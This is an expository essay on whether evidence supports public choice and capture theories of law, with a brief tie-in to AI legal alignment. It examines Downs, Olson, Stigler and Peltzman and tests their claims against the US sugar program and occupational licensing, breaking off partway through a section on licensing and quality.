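# Does the evidence support public choice and capture theories of law?

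## What public choice and capture theories claim about law

Public choice is the study of politics using the economist's assumption that voters, politicians and officials pursue their own interests. It took shape in the United States in the 1950s and 1960s and has since spread from economics into political science and law. Capture is a narrower, related idea, in which a regulated industry steadily steers a law or agency away from the public interest and toward its own. Both ideas compete with public-interest theory, which holds that legislatures adopt regulation to correct market failures (monopoly, pollution, products that buyers cannot judge) or to serve other widely shared aims. Ginsburg (2002), in *Ways of Criticizing Public Choice*, describes public choice as a set of hypotheses with a common method more than a single theory, so some of the hypotheses can turn out false without refuting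 the rest.

The hypotheses bear on an old question about the authority of law. People respect statutes partly because they believe everyone had a say in making them. If organised interests buy statutes, it is unclear why anyone should treat them as an expression of shared values.

Designers of AI systems now face the same question. A system that acts on its own needs some source of values, and democratic law is attractive because it is public and detailed, and voters can remove the people who make it. Legal alignment, the design of AI systems to act in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods, relies on these advantages. But if interest groups secured statutes in exchange for political support, a system that learned what matters from those statutes would learn what matters to those groups, and the text alone seldom shows which provisions they secured.

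### Inattentive voters and organised groups

Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, criticised economists for prescribing how governments should maximise social welfare without asking why the people who run governments would want to do it. He treated politicians like coal miners, who dig coal for the wages and benefit everyone else as a by-product. Parties in his model want the income, prestige and power of office, and they choose policies strictly as a means of winning votes.

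With perfect information this would do little harm to equality, since each citizen has one vote and a party gains nothing by trading one person's vote for another's. The harm arises because becoming informed takes effort, and a voter who studies the parties' records benefits only if his own vote decides the election. If p is the chance that it does, and B is what the better party is worth to him, then he can expect to gain at most p × B from political information. Suppose the better party is worth $1,000 to him and his chance of casting the decisive vote is one in ten million. His expected gain is a hundredth of a cent. Downs concluded that ignorance of politics is rational for most citizens in a large democracy, an idea now known as "rational ignorance." He made exceptions for people who enjoy following politics, expect a very close election, or need information to persuade voters or lobby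 the government.

Those last people matter most for law. Politicians are short of information too, and they need money to find out what voters want and to persuade them. Downs wrote that they can get it by selling policy favours to people who can pay in campaign contributions, friendly editorials or influence over others. He saw no dishonesty or irrationality in this. Unequal influence follows where wealth is unequal and information takes resources to obtain. The blog Cafe Hayek (2017) reproduces a passage from the book Downs published the same year, in which he concluded that "the election does not reflect the true consent of the governed." He thought party ideology gave voters some help, because it lets them compare two pictures of the good society instead of several hundred bills. Ideology helps them judge the general direction of policy, but it is much too coarse to help them spot a clause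 in a tariff schedule.

None of this yet explains why an industry would do any better than the public. An industry also consists of many members, and each would rather let the others pay for the lobbyist. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, attacked the assumption, then common across the social sciences, that people with a common interest will act together to further it. A favourable law is what he called a collective good: no member of the group can stop the others from enjoying it, whether or not they helped to pay. Let V_g be the value of the law to the whole group, C the cost of getting it, and F_i the fraction of the group's gain that goes to member i. That member has reason to get the law on his own account if

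F_i > C / V_g,

which is another way of writing that his own gain exceeds the entire cost. In a group of equals F_i is one divided by the number of members, so it shrinks as the group grows. Small groups may therefore act where large ones do not, though even small groups tend to buy less of the good than would suit them all, and the member with the biggest stake ends up carrying the rest.

Suppose a law moves $1 billion a year from 300 million people to 5,000 firms (the numbers are again invented). Each firm gains $200,000 on average, and each person loses $3.33. A firm might reasonably spend up to $200,000 a year to keep the law, which is enough to share the cost of a good lobbyist. A person might spend up to $3.33 to get rid of it, but finding out that the law exists would take half an hour, and most people's time is worth more than that.

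Under Olson's condition, an industry may fail to campaign for a law even when each firm has far more at stake than each member of the public. Say the campaign costs $1 million, so that C / V_g is one in a thousand. A firm with an average share has an F_i of one in 5,000, so it will not pay for the campaign alone. Five thousand equal firms would be a large group in Olson's sense and might do nothing. Inequality among the firms usually solves this problem. A firm with 2 per cent of the benefit gains $20 million a year, so it would profit from the campaign even if no other firm contributed. An organisation that already exists for a different purpose can also solve it. Olson argued that large lobbies depend on their other activities. They hold members by compulsion, or by offering them something that non-members do not get, and political power is a by-product. If a trade association can collect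 1 per cent of the gain from each firm, it receives an average of $2,000 per firm and $10 million in all. A 1 per cent levy on the public's loss would also raise $10 million, at about three cents a head, but collecting it from 300 million people would cost at least three cents each.

So producers have an advantage as much because they are unequal or already organised as because they are few. Ginsburg also notes later theoretical work by Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray in which large groups have the advantage under certain conditions.

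### Rents and the market for regulation

The $1 billion in the example is a rent, meaning income above what a competitive market would pay, here created by a legal restriction. Economists had long measured the harm of such restrictions as deadweight loss, the value lost when a restriction prevents exchanges that would have benefited both sides. They treated the rent itself as a transfer that left consumers poorer and firms richer by the same amount. Gordon Tullock in 1967 and Anne Krueger in 1974 objected that people spend real resources to obtain or keep a rent, which Krueger named rent seeking. If ten equally placed firms compete for a licence worth $1 million, each may be willing to spend close to $100,000 on lawyers and lobbyists, and together they can use up the whole million without producing anything. On this view, the social cost of a bad law can be much larger than its deadweight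 loss, and the winners may keep much less than the law appears to give them.

George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) treats politics as a market involving voters, groups and politicians. Its central thesis is that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Industries want to use the state's power to coerce, which no private firm has, for four purposes: to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold down substitutes (as butter producers would like to do with margarine) and fix prices. The sellers are political parties, which need votes and resources. An industry provides both through contributions, fund-raising, jobs for party workers, and campaigns to rally its friends and disperse its opponents.

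By Stigler's figures, the quotas then limiting oil imports cost American consumers $5 billion or more a year, while the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He argued that the industry sought quotas instead because a cash subsidy attracts new refiners, who claim part of it, whereas a quota can go to the firms already there. He therefore hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will seek to control entry. He was sure that voters would have rejected the oil quotas in a direct and informed vote, and he granted that his theory would be in trouble if they did not. But voters only choose representatives, who decide on hundreds of matters at once, and a representative who refuses ten large industries their favours makes ten determined enemies without gaining a durable coalition of friends.

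Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to the road. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for a truck that served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds for one that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, Stigler found that limits were looser where rail hauls were long (and trucks less of a threat), where farmers owned many trucks, and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks, where road quality no longer had a statistically significant effect. The pattern fits his theory well. But Stigler included road quality because the public would worry about heavy trucks breaking up weak roads, so the four-wheel result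 reflects an ordinary public concern as well as two organised interests.

Stigler also hedged more than his reputation suggests. He wrote that not every large industry gets what it wants, and that the political process gives outsiders a say in an industry's decisions. It also favours small firms over large ones: the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, the largest 3.8 per cent. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler nonetheless thought that economists who criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator of railways and trucking, for its pro-railroad policies might as well criticise a grocery chain for selling groceries.

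### The price a vote-seeking regulator would choose

In Stigler's account one group outbids the others and takes the prize. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, accepted most of Stigler's premises and showed that a politician in search of votes would not hand over all of it. His regulator maximises a majority, M(p, π). The majority falls as the price p rises, because consumers dislike paying more, and grows with the industry's profit π, because producers return the favour. Profit depends in turn on price and cost, π = f(p, c). The best the regulator can do is to set the price where

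M_π × f_p = −M_p.

The left side is the number of votes that a small price rise gains from producers, which equals the extra profit (f_p) times the votes that each dollar of profit yields (M_π). The right side is the number of votes that the same rise loses among consumers. As long as consumers mind a higher price, the right side is positive, so f_p must be positive too. At the monopoly price, f_p is zero because profit is at its peak. The regulator therefore sets a price below the monopoly price.

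In this theory, a regulator seeking votes generally sets a price between the competitive and monopoly levels, as a hypothetical market illustrates. Buyers take 100 − p units when the price is p dollars, and each unit costs $20 to make. Competition would bring the price down to $20, while a monopolist would charge $60 and earn $1,600. Cutting the monopoly price by one dollar costs the industry $1 and gains consumers $40.50, a trade most politicians would accept. Raising the price from $20 to $21 gives the industry $79 and costs consumers $79.50. The regulator gains votes by raising the price above $20 only if a dollar for producers yields more votes than a dollar for consumers, which Olson's argument gives reason to expect. If it yields three times as many votes, the best price for the regulator is $52; if it yields ten times as many, the best price is about $58, still below the monopoly price.

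Some of what follows from the model is surprising. Peltzman expected regulation to lean toward producers in depressions and toward consumers in booms. He expected the most profitable regulated firms to have the lowest prices, whereas a simple capture story would take high profits and high prices together as the mark of a captured regulator. A regulator can also divide consumers and give some of them a subsidised price, so that part of the losing side joins the winners. But Peltzman set aside the question of who gets how much, and without an answer to it almost any price between the two extremes is consistent with the model. (Gary Becker later modelled the pressure groups themselves, competing against each other for influence.)

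### Four claims and what would count against them

These writers make four claims that can be tested separately. For each claim, the table gives an observation that would count against it.

| Claim | Main source | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Voter claim: voters are self-interested and ill-informed | Downs | People vote by the state of the national economy even when their own finances have moved the other way |
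| Group claim: small groups out-organise large ones | Olson | A compact industry loses its rents to a reform whose gains go to millions of unorganised consumers |
| Legislator claim: legislators trade policy for money and votes | Downs and Stigler | Legislators' own ideology predicts their votes better than the interests of donors and constituents do |
| Agency claim: agencies serve those they regulate | Stigler | An agency imposes large and lasting losses on its industry and gives it no matching protection from rivals |

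Bad laws that survive for decades seem to support the group claim, but legislators' caution alone may keep such laws in place, even without a lobby to protect them. In *Regulation in Theory and Practice*, Joskow and Noll (1981) reported that economists almost unanimously wanted to end price and entry controls in several competitive industries. They attributed the slow pace of reform partly to the familiar problem that those who would lose from it were organised while those who would gain were dispersed. They also attributed it to legislators' fear of the disruption that comes in the first years after a long-standing control ends.

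Peltzman (1981) gave an early counterexample to the agency claim in *Current Developments in the Economics of Regulation*. If the Interstate Commerce Commission existed to run a cartel for truckers and railways, he asked, why did it preserve excess railway capacity at great cost to the railways' owners and for the benefit of a few shippers? A defender can always reply that the railways got something else in exchange. Stigler left room for a similar reply when he wrote that his theory could also account for regulations that plainly hurt an industry. Such a reply is fair only if someone then finds and measures that other benefit.

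### The strong thesis and the weak thesis

The importance of the four claims for the standing of law depends on how often they hold. The strong thesis is that organised interests decide most law, and that a statute that serves the public is an exception or an accident. The weak thesis is that they tilt some law but leave a good deal of it roughly where voters or public-spirited officials would have put it. Public-interest theory in its plain form does not treat even this weaker influence as a regular part of lawmaking. Peltzman complained in 1976 that older versions of the theory came close to treating regulation as a free good, as if a market failure were enough to produce its own remedy.

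Stigler's "as a rule" belongs to the strong thesis, which met doubts early. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, thought the economists' version of capture the most promising one available but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it. Ginsburg reviewed three decades of tests and concluded that they had not confirmed the most negative implications of public choice. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, the publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists five core weaknesses in Stigler's article. The first is overclaiming, and the essay cites the "as a rule" sentence as its example. Another anniversary piece, ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), calls the evidence of political distortion overwhelming but denies that regulation is always worse than the problem it is meant to fix. Peltzman, too, now favours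 a less absolute reading. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his example of the American banking reforms of 2010, which were meant to make banks safer but imposed compliance costs that led many smaller banks to leave the business.

A list of captured statutes supports only the weak thesis. The strong thesis is about proportions, so supporting it also requires counting the laws that organised interests did not get. Showing that producers gained from a law is not enough either. Peltzman's 1981 essay describes work by Robert Leone and John Jackson on pollution control in the paper industry, where members of Congress from districts with large mills did not oppose stricter rules. The rules burdened new mills more than established ones, and by a crude estimate they brought capital gains of $200 million against losses of about $2 million. On the strong thesis,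 the rules were meant to protect the established mills, while on the weak thesis, people wanted cleaner water and the established mills shaped the details in their own favour. Choosing between these readings requires knowing how much harm the pollution did and how much of it the rules prevented. Peltzman observed that economists had put great effort into measuring producers' gains and very little into measuring market failures. A literature with that imbalance will tend to find capture whether or not capture is the main explanation.

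## The US sugar program and farm subsidies

Few American laws fit the group claim as well as the sugar program. A few thousand growers gain a great deal from it, more than 300 million people lose a few dollars each, and it has continued despite decades of criticism from economists. Congress taxed imported sugar as early as 1789, but the current program dates from the 1981 farm law. Every farm bill since has renewed or strengthened it, according to Harvard's HKS Student Policy Review.

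### How the program raises the price

Under the sugar program, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) lends money to companies that process sugar cane and sugar beets, at a rate per pound set by Congress, and takes the sugar as collateral. A processor can either repay the loan or keep the money and hand over the sugar. If the loan rate is 24 cents a pound and the market price falls to 20 cents, a processor that sells the sugar and repays the loan is 4 cents a pound worse off than one that hands it over. Since processors have no reason to sell for less than the loan rate, the rate acts as a price floor.

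A price floor alone could leave the Treasury with warehouses full of sugar. Since 2002 the law has therefore told USDA to run the program at no cost to the government as far as practicable, which means keeping the market price above the floor. USDA does this by limiting supply. Marketing allotments cap how much sugar domestic processors may sell for human consumption, though the total allowed must be at least 85 per cent of expected national demand. Tariff-rate quotas limit imports by charging a duty of about 0.7 cents a pound on a fixed quantity of raw sugar and 15.4 cents a pound on anything above it. Mexico, which supplies nearly half of American sugar imports, had free access from 2008 until 2014, when it accepted minimum prices and limits on quantity. If a surplus builds up anyway, USDA must buy sugar and sell it to ethanol makers.

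The program needs both limits. With quotas alone, American growers could expand until the price fell, and with allotments alone, foreign sugar would fill the gap. Together they keep the price up and shift the program's cost from the federal budget to food prices. The growers' lobby, the American Sugar Alliance, defends the program on this ground. Its *Two Crops, One Commodity* points out that processors repay the loans with interest and that the policy is designed to cost taxpayers nothing. That is a fair description of the budget, but taxpayers still bear the cost when they buy food. Stigler's oil refiners similarly preferred a quota to a cash subsidy.

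### Cost per person and gain per farm

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, gives the fullest official account of the sugar program's costs in *Sugar Program* (2023). In 2022 refined beet sugar sold wholesale for 52.3 cents a pound in the United States, compared with a world price of 24.2 cents. This gap overstates the program's effect on the American price, because shipping costs money and opening the American market would raise the world price. The studies GAO reviewed estimate that the program raises the American price of refined sugar by 26 to 62 per cent.

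The report relies on three studies for the total cost: GAO's own earlier *Sugar Program* (2000), Won Koo (2002), and Joshua Lewer and Lisa Parrish (2020). The table lists them alongside a separate estimate for 1998 from *Sugar Program Revisited* (Beghin, El Osta and colleagues, 2003).

| Estimate | Yearly loss to sugar users | Yearly gain to producers | Yearly net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2000 (2022 dollars) | $2.5–3.4 billion | $1.4–1.8 billion | $1.1–1.6 billion |
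| Koo (2022 dollars) | $3.3 billion | $2.2 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Lewer and Parrish (2022 dollars) | $3.5 billion | $2.7 billion | $0.78 billion |
| Beghin and colleagues (1999 dollars) | $1.9 billion | $1.05 billion | $0.53 billion (deadweight loss) |

The first three net losses are larger than the deadweight loss because they include money that users lose to foreign exporters with a share of the quota, who sell at the high American price, and to the Treasury, which collects duties. Lewer and Parrish put those duties at $551 million a year, and subtracting them leaves a deadweight loss of $227 million. By their figures, the program is mostly a transfer, with little waste by comparison. The older studies imply more waste. All of these studies rest on assumptions about how growers and shoppers respond to prices, and all predate the changes that Congress made in 2025.

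A later paper, Beghin and Elobeid's *The Impact of the U.S. Sugar Program Redux*, estimated that abolishing the program would benefit consumers by $2.9 billion to $3.5 billion a year and create 17,000 to 20,000 jobs in food manufacturing and related industries. The Sweetener Users Association, which represents companies that buy sugar, commissioned the paper. GAO still used it because it had passed peer review and its results were close to those of the other studies.

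The cost comes to between $3 and $10 per person each year. The range is wide because nobody knows how much of the higher price food manufacturers pass on to consumers. The burden falls more heavily on the poor, who spend a larger share of their income on food.

On the producers' side, GAO divides the gain among about 14,000 sugar farms and gets $100,000 to $190,000 each. This assumes that processors pass all of their benefit on to farmers. It probably understates the gain per farmer, because the count treats each rental arrangement as a separate farm, so a grower who rents from three landlords on shares is counted three times. *U.S. Trade Policy Gouges American Sugar Consumers*, written around 2014 by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposes the program, counts 3,913 beet farms and 666 cane farms. Dividing the same total gain among those farms gives roughly $300,000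 to $590,000 each.

The average also hides the inequality between farms, which Olson thought important. The largest 1 per cent of sugar farms plant a quarter of the acres, and some in Florida have more than 20,000 acres of cane. If the gain is proportional to acreage, each of those 140 or so farms receives between $2.5 million and $4.8 million a year, so it would be worth it for one farm to pay for a million-dollar lobbying campaign alone. The smaller growers are already organised for other reasons. At least 11 of the 13 processors that received allotments in 2022 were co-operatives or belonged to families or companies that also own sugar farms. Beet growers need a nearby factory because beets spoil, and the co-operative that runs the factory can also pay a lobbyist.

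### Votes in Congress

Opponents have tried many times to cut the program and have sometimes come close. In 1996 the House voted 217 to 208 against phasing it out, so the result would have been reversed if five members had switched sides. In 2013 a reform lost 221 to 206 in the House, and a similar reform lost 54 to 45 in the Senate. The next attempt in the House, in 2018, failed 278 to 137. Members of both parties voted on each side in these votes.

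Sugar growers give far more money to politicians than the size of their industry suggests. The Heritage Foundation calculated that sugar accounted for 33 per cent of the campaign donations of all crop industries, but only 1.3 per cent of the value of farm output. But donations could be a result of political support as easily as a cause of it. A member with beet growers in the district has reason to vote for the program without any donation, and growers have reason to help keep that member in office. In a 1998 study, Jonathan Brooks, Colin Cameron and Colin Carter addressed this problem by modelling contributions and congressional votes on sugar together, and they found evidence that contributions influenced votes. Even a modest influence could matter when five members decide the outcome, though it would not explain the other two hundred votes.

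Geography explains some of the support for the sugar program in Congress. Farmers grow cane or beets in at least 14 states, which have 28 senators between them, and several of those states have few people and a lot of farmland. Legislators from those states can also trade votes with colleagues who want help for wheat, cotton or milk. Vote trading still serves an organised interest, but it doesn't require donations, so a study of donations alone will miss it.

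The growers' largest recent victory came in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law of July 2025. The Fence Post's *Sugar industry wins higher support prices, but faces other problems* reports that the law raised the loan rate for raw cane sugar from 19.75 to 24 cents a pound (about 22 per cent) and for refined beet sugar from about 25.4 to 32.77 cents (about 29 per cent). The increases last through 2031, and USDA called them the first meaningful ones in 40 years. NOTUS's *Republicans Are All About MAHA — And Propping Up the Sugar Industry* notes that the industry was among the biggest agricultural spenders in the previous election campaign and won despite years of complaints from right-wing think tanks. Members of Congress approved the new rates as one section of a law hundreds of pages long, much as Stigler would have expected.

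The higher rates raise the floor for sugar prices, which matters only when the market price falls close to it, so they do not raise the market price by the same amount. Market prices had stayed well above the old floor for about a decade, but by late 2025 refined beet sugar was only about 16 per cent above the new one.

### The attempt to end crop subsidies

Sugar is unusual among farm programs because shoppers pay most of the cost. The main crop programs use public money to pay growers of corn, soybeans, wheat, cotton, rice and peanuts when prices or revenues fall below a set level. Payments depend largely on how much land a farm has enrolled, so large farms collect most of the money. Many recipients are better off than the average taxpayer.

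In 1996 Congress tried to end farm payments that rose when prices fell. The Federal Agriculture Improvement and Reform Act replaced them with fixed payments that were to shrink over seven years regardless of the market. It also let farmers plant nearly whatever they liked. The reform was less of a defeat for an organised group than it looks, because crop prices were high at the time and the old system would have paid out little. Farmers who accepted the fixed payments did better in the first years than they would have without the reform. When prices fell in 1998, Congress added emergency aid, and it did so again in each of the next three years. A new farm law in 2002 brought back payments tied to prices.

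The growers had therefore accepted the reform while it paid them and escaped it when it no longer did, which supports the claim about interest groups. It is less clear that voters objected. Many people who would never choose to pay double for sugar might be glad to help a farmer through a bad year, even if they would not give the largest payments to the largest farms.

Sugar was largely exempt from the experiment. The 1996 law kept a loan program for it, and *Section 10312* (2025) sets the new rates by adding a line to that law's section on sugar loans. The 2025 act also raised support for other crops. Before it passed, the Congressional Research Service's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act (H.R. 1)* listed higher guaranteed prices and revenues, higher limits on payments to each farmer, and a chance to enrol more land. The enacted version kept these increases. Zulauf (2025), an agricultural economist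 at Ohio State University, notes that it also tightened the work requirements for food assistance to poor households.

### How well the group claim explains sugar

Anne Krueger, who coined the term "rent seeking," studied the program's history in *The Political Economy of Controls: American Sugar* (1990) and concluded that simple interest-group theory does not explain how it evolved. The 1934 quotas were partly diplomatic, since officials hoped that a higher price would calm an unstable Cuba. Congress let the Sugar Act expire in 1974, when world prices were high, and only later rebuilt the system. High sugar prices had also helped create a market for corn syrup, whose makers became strong supporters of the program even though it predated their industry. A theory that derives laws from a fixed set of interests cannot account for this, because the program helped create one of the interests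 that later supported it.

The program was also a poor bargain from early on. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes a 1938 *Yale Law Journal* estimate that protection cost consumers $300 million a year, with no provision for moving production to the fields that could grow sugar most cheaply. Experts have known the cost for more than 80 years, but their knowledge has done little to change the law, which fits Downs's account of rational ignorance.

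Growers argue that the program is more than a favour to them because foreign subsidies push the world price of sugar below what an efficient farm needs. GAO does find that American production costs are slightly below the world average. But Brazil, which supplies 40 per cent of world exports, gives its growers no measurable support, while American growers get 42 per cent of their revenue from government policy. Any foreign subsidies that do make sugar cheaper would also benefit American shoppers.

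The sugar users' losses are harder to explain with the group claim. Makers of sweets, biscuits and cereals are large companies with their own trade association, and by GAO's figures they might bear between zero and 55 per cent of the cost, or up to $1.8 billion a year. At the upper end, they have about as much at stake as the growers, so Olson's logic would predict a close contest between two organised groups. Instead, the users have lost nearly every important fight over the program since 1981.

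A defender can reply that the users have little reason to fight because they pass the cost on to their customers. This reply is fair in principle because it can be measured, but the wide range shows that nobody has yet measured it precisely. It also fits some firms better than others. Sugar makes up only 9 to 10 per cent of material costs even for confectionery and chocolate, and some confectioners have expanded in Canada or Mexico instead of fighting over the law. On the other hand, Beghin and Elobeid's model implies that the confectionery workforce was 31 per cent smaller in 2020 than it would have been without the program, and so that the industry has not passed on the whole cost.

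Sugar users do win some small changes. The United States still divides much of its import quota among foreign countries using data about 40 years old, and some of those countries cannot fill their shares, so less sugar arrives than planned. The 2025 law requires officials to reassign the unused shares sooner. Users welcomed the change, according to the farm news service Agri-Pulse. The old method helped growers, but it may have survived through neglect. Either way, the sugar program is better evidence about Congress than about captured agencies, because Congress wrote the loan rates, the minimum allotments and the instruction to avoid cost to the Treasury.

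The sugar program shows that a small, well-organised industry can take billions of dollars a year from the public and defend the arrangement through repeated recorded votes. The group claim needs this to be possible, and a theory of politics that ruled it out would be wrong. But writers on public choice often cite sugar because it is an extreme case. In 2017 the US International Trade Commission found that import restraints raised the price of imported refined sugar by nearly 57 per cent, compared with about 21 per cent for butter, the next most protected good. Most fruit and vegetable growers receive little from the main crop programs, though many of these crops have few growers, who sell to the same millions of shoppers. Olson's logic explains how sugar growers keep their advantage but not why lettuce growers never got one.

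## Occupational licensing

Unlike Congress with sugar, state legislatures usually leave the details of occupational licensing to a board, so licensing bears on the claim about agencies as well as the one about groups. A licence is government permission to do a certain kind of work, and working without one is an offence. According to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Occupational Licensing*, applicants typically complete a set amount of training, pass an examination, pay fees and satisfy a standard of "good moral character". States also have milder options. Certification reserves a job title for people who have qualified but lets anyone do the work, and registration requires only that practitioners notify the state.

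Licensing boards write detailed rules, oversee examinations and discipline licence holders. Usually, most of their members work in the occupation they regulate. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, in *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017), counted 1,790 boards and found that the law requires a majority of licensed practitioners on about 85 per cent of them. Practitioners know the work better than anyone else, but they gain when fewer people enter the occupation.

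*The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) traces state and federal laws on more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. The share of workers in licensed occupations rose from about 6 per cent in 1950 to more than 20 per cent. New laws account for much of the rise, but even without them the share would have reached 12 per cent because of growth in jobs that states already licensed, such as those in health care. The latest official figure, from a survey that asks workers about their own licences, is that 21.6 per cent of employed people, or about 35 million, held one in 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*). The share was 71 per cent among health practitioners and 7 per cent in food preparation and serving.

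### What each explanation predicts

According to capture theory, practitioners ask for licensing because it keeps out competitors and raises their pay. According to public-interest theory, the state requires licenses because customers cannot tell good work from bad. George Akerlof showed in 1970 how this ignorance can drive good work out of a market. Suppose half the practitioners in a trade are careful and half are careless. Careful work costs $80 to provide and is worth $100 to a customer, while careless work costs $30 and is worth $40. A customer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $70. Careful practitioners cannot cover their costs at that price, so they leave, and only careless work remains.

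If a licence keeps out the careless half of practitioners, and competition holds prices at cost, the price might rise from $30 to $80 while the value of a purchase to the customer rises from $40 to $100. Each customer would then gain $20 from a purchase instead of $10. If the licence raised the price without improving the work, customers would be worse off. Higher prices and fewer practitioners are poor evidence of capture because they can occur in either case.

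| | Capture account | Public-interest account |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Rise | Usually rise |
| Quality | Stays the same or falls | Improves |
| Which occupations states license first | Those best able to organise | Those where mistakes are serious and hard for customers to foresee |
| When laws pass | After practitioners organise or face new competition | As buyers and sellers become strangers and the work grows more specialised |

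Law and Kim (2004), in *Specialization and Regulation*, point out that most of the evidence for capture also fits the view that licensing protects the public. Even lobbying by practitioners fits both views, since careful practitioners lose business to careless ones. Law and Kim repeat a story from a 1952 report by the Council of State Governments, in which a governor asks the representatives of a trade whether they want a licence to protect the public or to limit competition, and their spokesman replies that they are "interested in a little of each."

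### When states passed licensing laws

Stigler tested his theory on the dates at which states first licensed 11 occupations. For each occupation he estimated

year of licensing = a + b₁ × (share of the state's workforce) + b₂ × (fraction working in large cities).

He expected both b₁ and b₂ to be negative, because a bigger occupation has more votes and members who live in the same city are easier to organise. For physicians b₂ was −23.8, so a state where the share of doctors in large cities was 10 percentage points higher licensed them about 2.4 years earlier.

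The overall fit was poor. The two measures explained 33 per cent of the variation between states for veterinarians, less than 1 per cent for embalmers and no more than 18 per cent for any other occupation. Only nine of the 22 coefficients were statistically significant, though all nine had the expected sign. Stigler called his results "not robust" and attributed this partly to crude data. For example, he had to use the number of barbers in 1930, although 14 states were licensing barbers by 1910.

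When he pooled the occupations, an occupation's concentration in cities predicted earlier licensing, but its size did not. The public-interest account also predicts this effect of cities, because people there often buy from strangers, while people in a village know which dentist to avoid. Law and Kim studied 11 occupations between 1880 and 1930 and also found that more urban states adopted licensing sooner, which they interpreted as a sign of customers' ignorance.

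Stigler's comparison between professions is just as ambiguous. In 1960 about 40 per cent of people in the licensed professions he examined worked for an employer, compared with 88 per cent in the unlicensed ones. He argued that employers resist licensing because it raises wages. But employers also have less need of licences, because an engineering firm can judge an engineer far better than a patient can judge a surgeon.

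Carollo and colleagues separated the accounts more successfully by scoring occupations on the consequences of error, the complexity of the tasks and the amount of contact with customers. An occupation one standard deviation higher on any of these scores was 7 to 9 percentage points more likely to be regulated in a given state in 2020. States also tended to regulate riskier and more complex occupations earlier. Barbers and cosmetologists are notable exceptions, because every state licenses them even though they score low on both risk and complexity.

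The same researchers found that organisation had strong effects. In nine large professions, the chance that a state regulated the profession rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years after practitioners founded a state association. Some of this rise could be reverse causation, because practitioners may found an association when a licensing law already looks likely. A separate test on immigration is less open to that objection. The researchers predicted that a new wave of immigrants from a country would bring more competition to Ohio's barbers if earlier immigrants from that country had often settled in Ohio and often worked as barbers elsewhere. Between the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, occupations more exposed to such competition were more likely to gain regulation. Some laws of the period even required US citizenship. So the dates support both accounts, and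 the influence of practitioners is clearer here than in Stigler's own regression.

### Effects on pay and entry

Licensed workers earn about 30 per cent more than unlicensed ones, but they are also older and better educated. To isolate the effect of the licence, Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, studied occupations that only some states license, such as dental assistants, who need a licence in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. Using survey data on about 625,000 workers from 2015 to 2018, they compared each occupation with the same occupation in other states and with other occupations in the same state. They estimate that going from no licensing to full licensing raises wages by 15 per cent and hours per worker by 3 per cent, but cuts employment by 29 per cent. They think these effects are modestly overstated, because some licensed workers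 report having no licence.

The comparison assumes that states' licensing choices are unrelated to other influences on employment. Law and Kim found that states with more practitioners were more likely to license them. This could bias the comparison, but it would make the fall in employment look smaller than it is.

Kleiner and Soltas estimate that the average net loss from licensing is 12 per cent of an occupation's total surplus, the value that workers and customers together get from trading its services. Customers bear 30 per cent of this loss. They pay higher prices, but their greater willingness to pay for licensed work offsets 80 per cent of the increase, so licensing appears to improve quality somewhat despite the net loss. Workers bear the other 70 per cent, because higher wages repay only about 60 per cent of the cost of the required training.

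Workers already in a trade lobby for licensing rules that leave workers as a whole worse off, because most licensing laws exempt them from at least some of the new requirements. They get the higher wage without paying for the training, and the loss falls on those who enter later.

These estimates do not directly cover surgeons or lawyers, whom every state licenses. When Kleiner and Soltas extended the pattern in their data to such occupations, they estimated that licensing raised customers' willingness to pay by 50 per cent, enough to make licensing beneficial overall. The extrapolation is uncertain because no state today has unlicensed surgeons for comparison. Their method also assumes that customers value training correctly and that bad work harms nobody else. Either assumption could lead it to miss benefits of licensing.

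In *The New Closed Shop?* (2017), the sociologist Beth Redbird followed some 300 census occupations over three decades as state laws changed, and found that licensing neither raised wages nor reduced competition. She also found that it increased entry by historically disadvantaged groups. She argues that a licence sets out a clear route into an occupation, which can help people who lack the right contacts. Law and Kim's older data offer some support. Early licensing slowed entry into only four of their 11 occupations (architects, dentists, physicians and veterinarians), and the number of beauticians grew faster.

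Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. A new law that exempts current practitioners may take years to affect wages, so a study of wage changes around its adoption can miss much of the effect. Census categories also mix licensed jobs with unlicensed ones, which makes the measured effect of a law smaller. Kleiner and Soltas largely avoid this problem by using the share of workers who say they hold a licence. Their finding of a wage gain therefore seems more likely to be right for the occupations they cover, but Redbird's result is a good reason not to assume that every licence is a barrier to entry.

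### Effects on quality

The two accounts differ most on quality, which is also the hardest thing to measure. Law and Kim used deaths as a measure, comparing states as they tightened medical licensing between 1900 and 1930. They found that stricter rules went with fewer deaths of infants, of mothers and from appendicitis, but had no significant effect on deaths from cancer, which even the best doctors of the time could do little to prevent. This pattern suggests better doctors more than a general improvement in health. Diabetes is an exception, because deaths from it did not fall significantly even though insulin became available in the 1920s.

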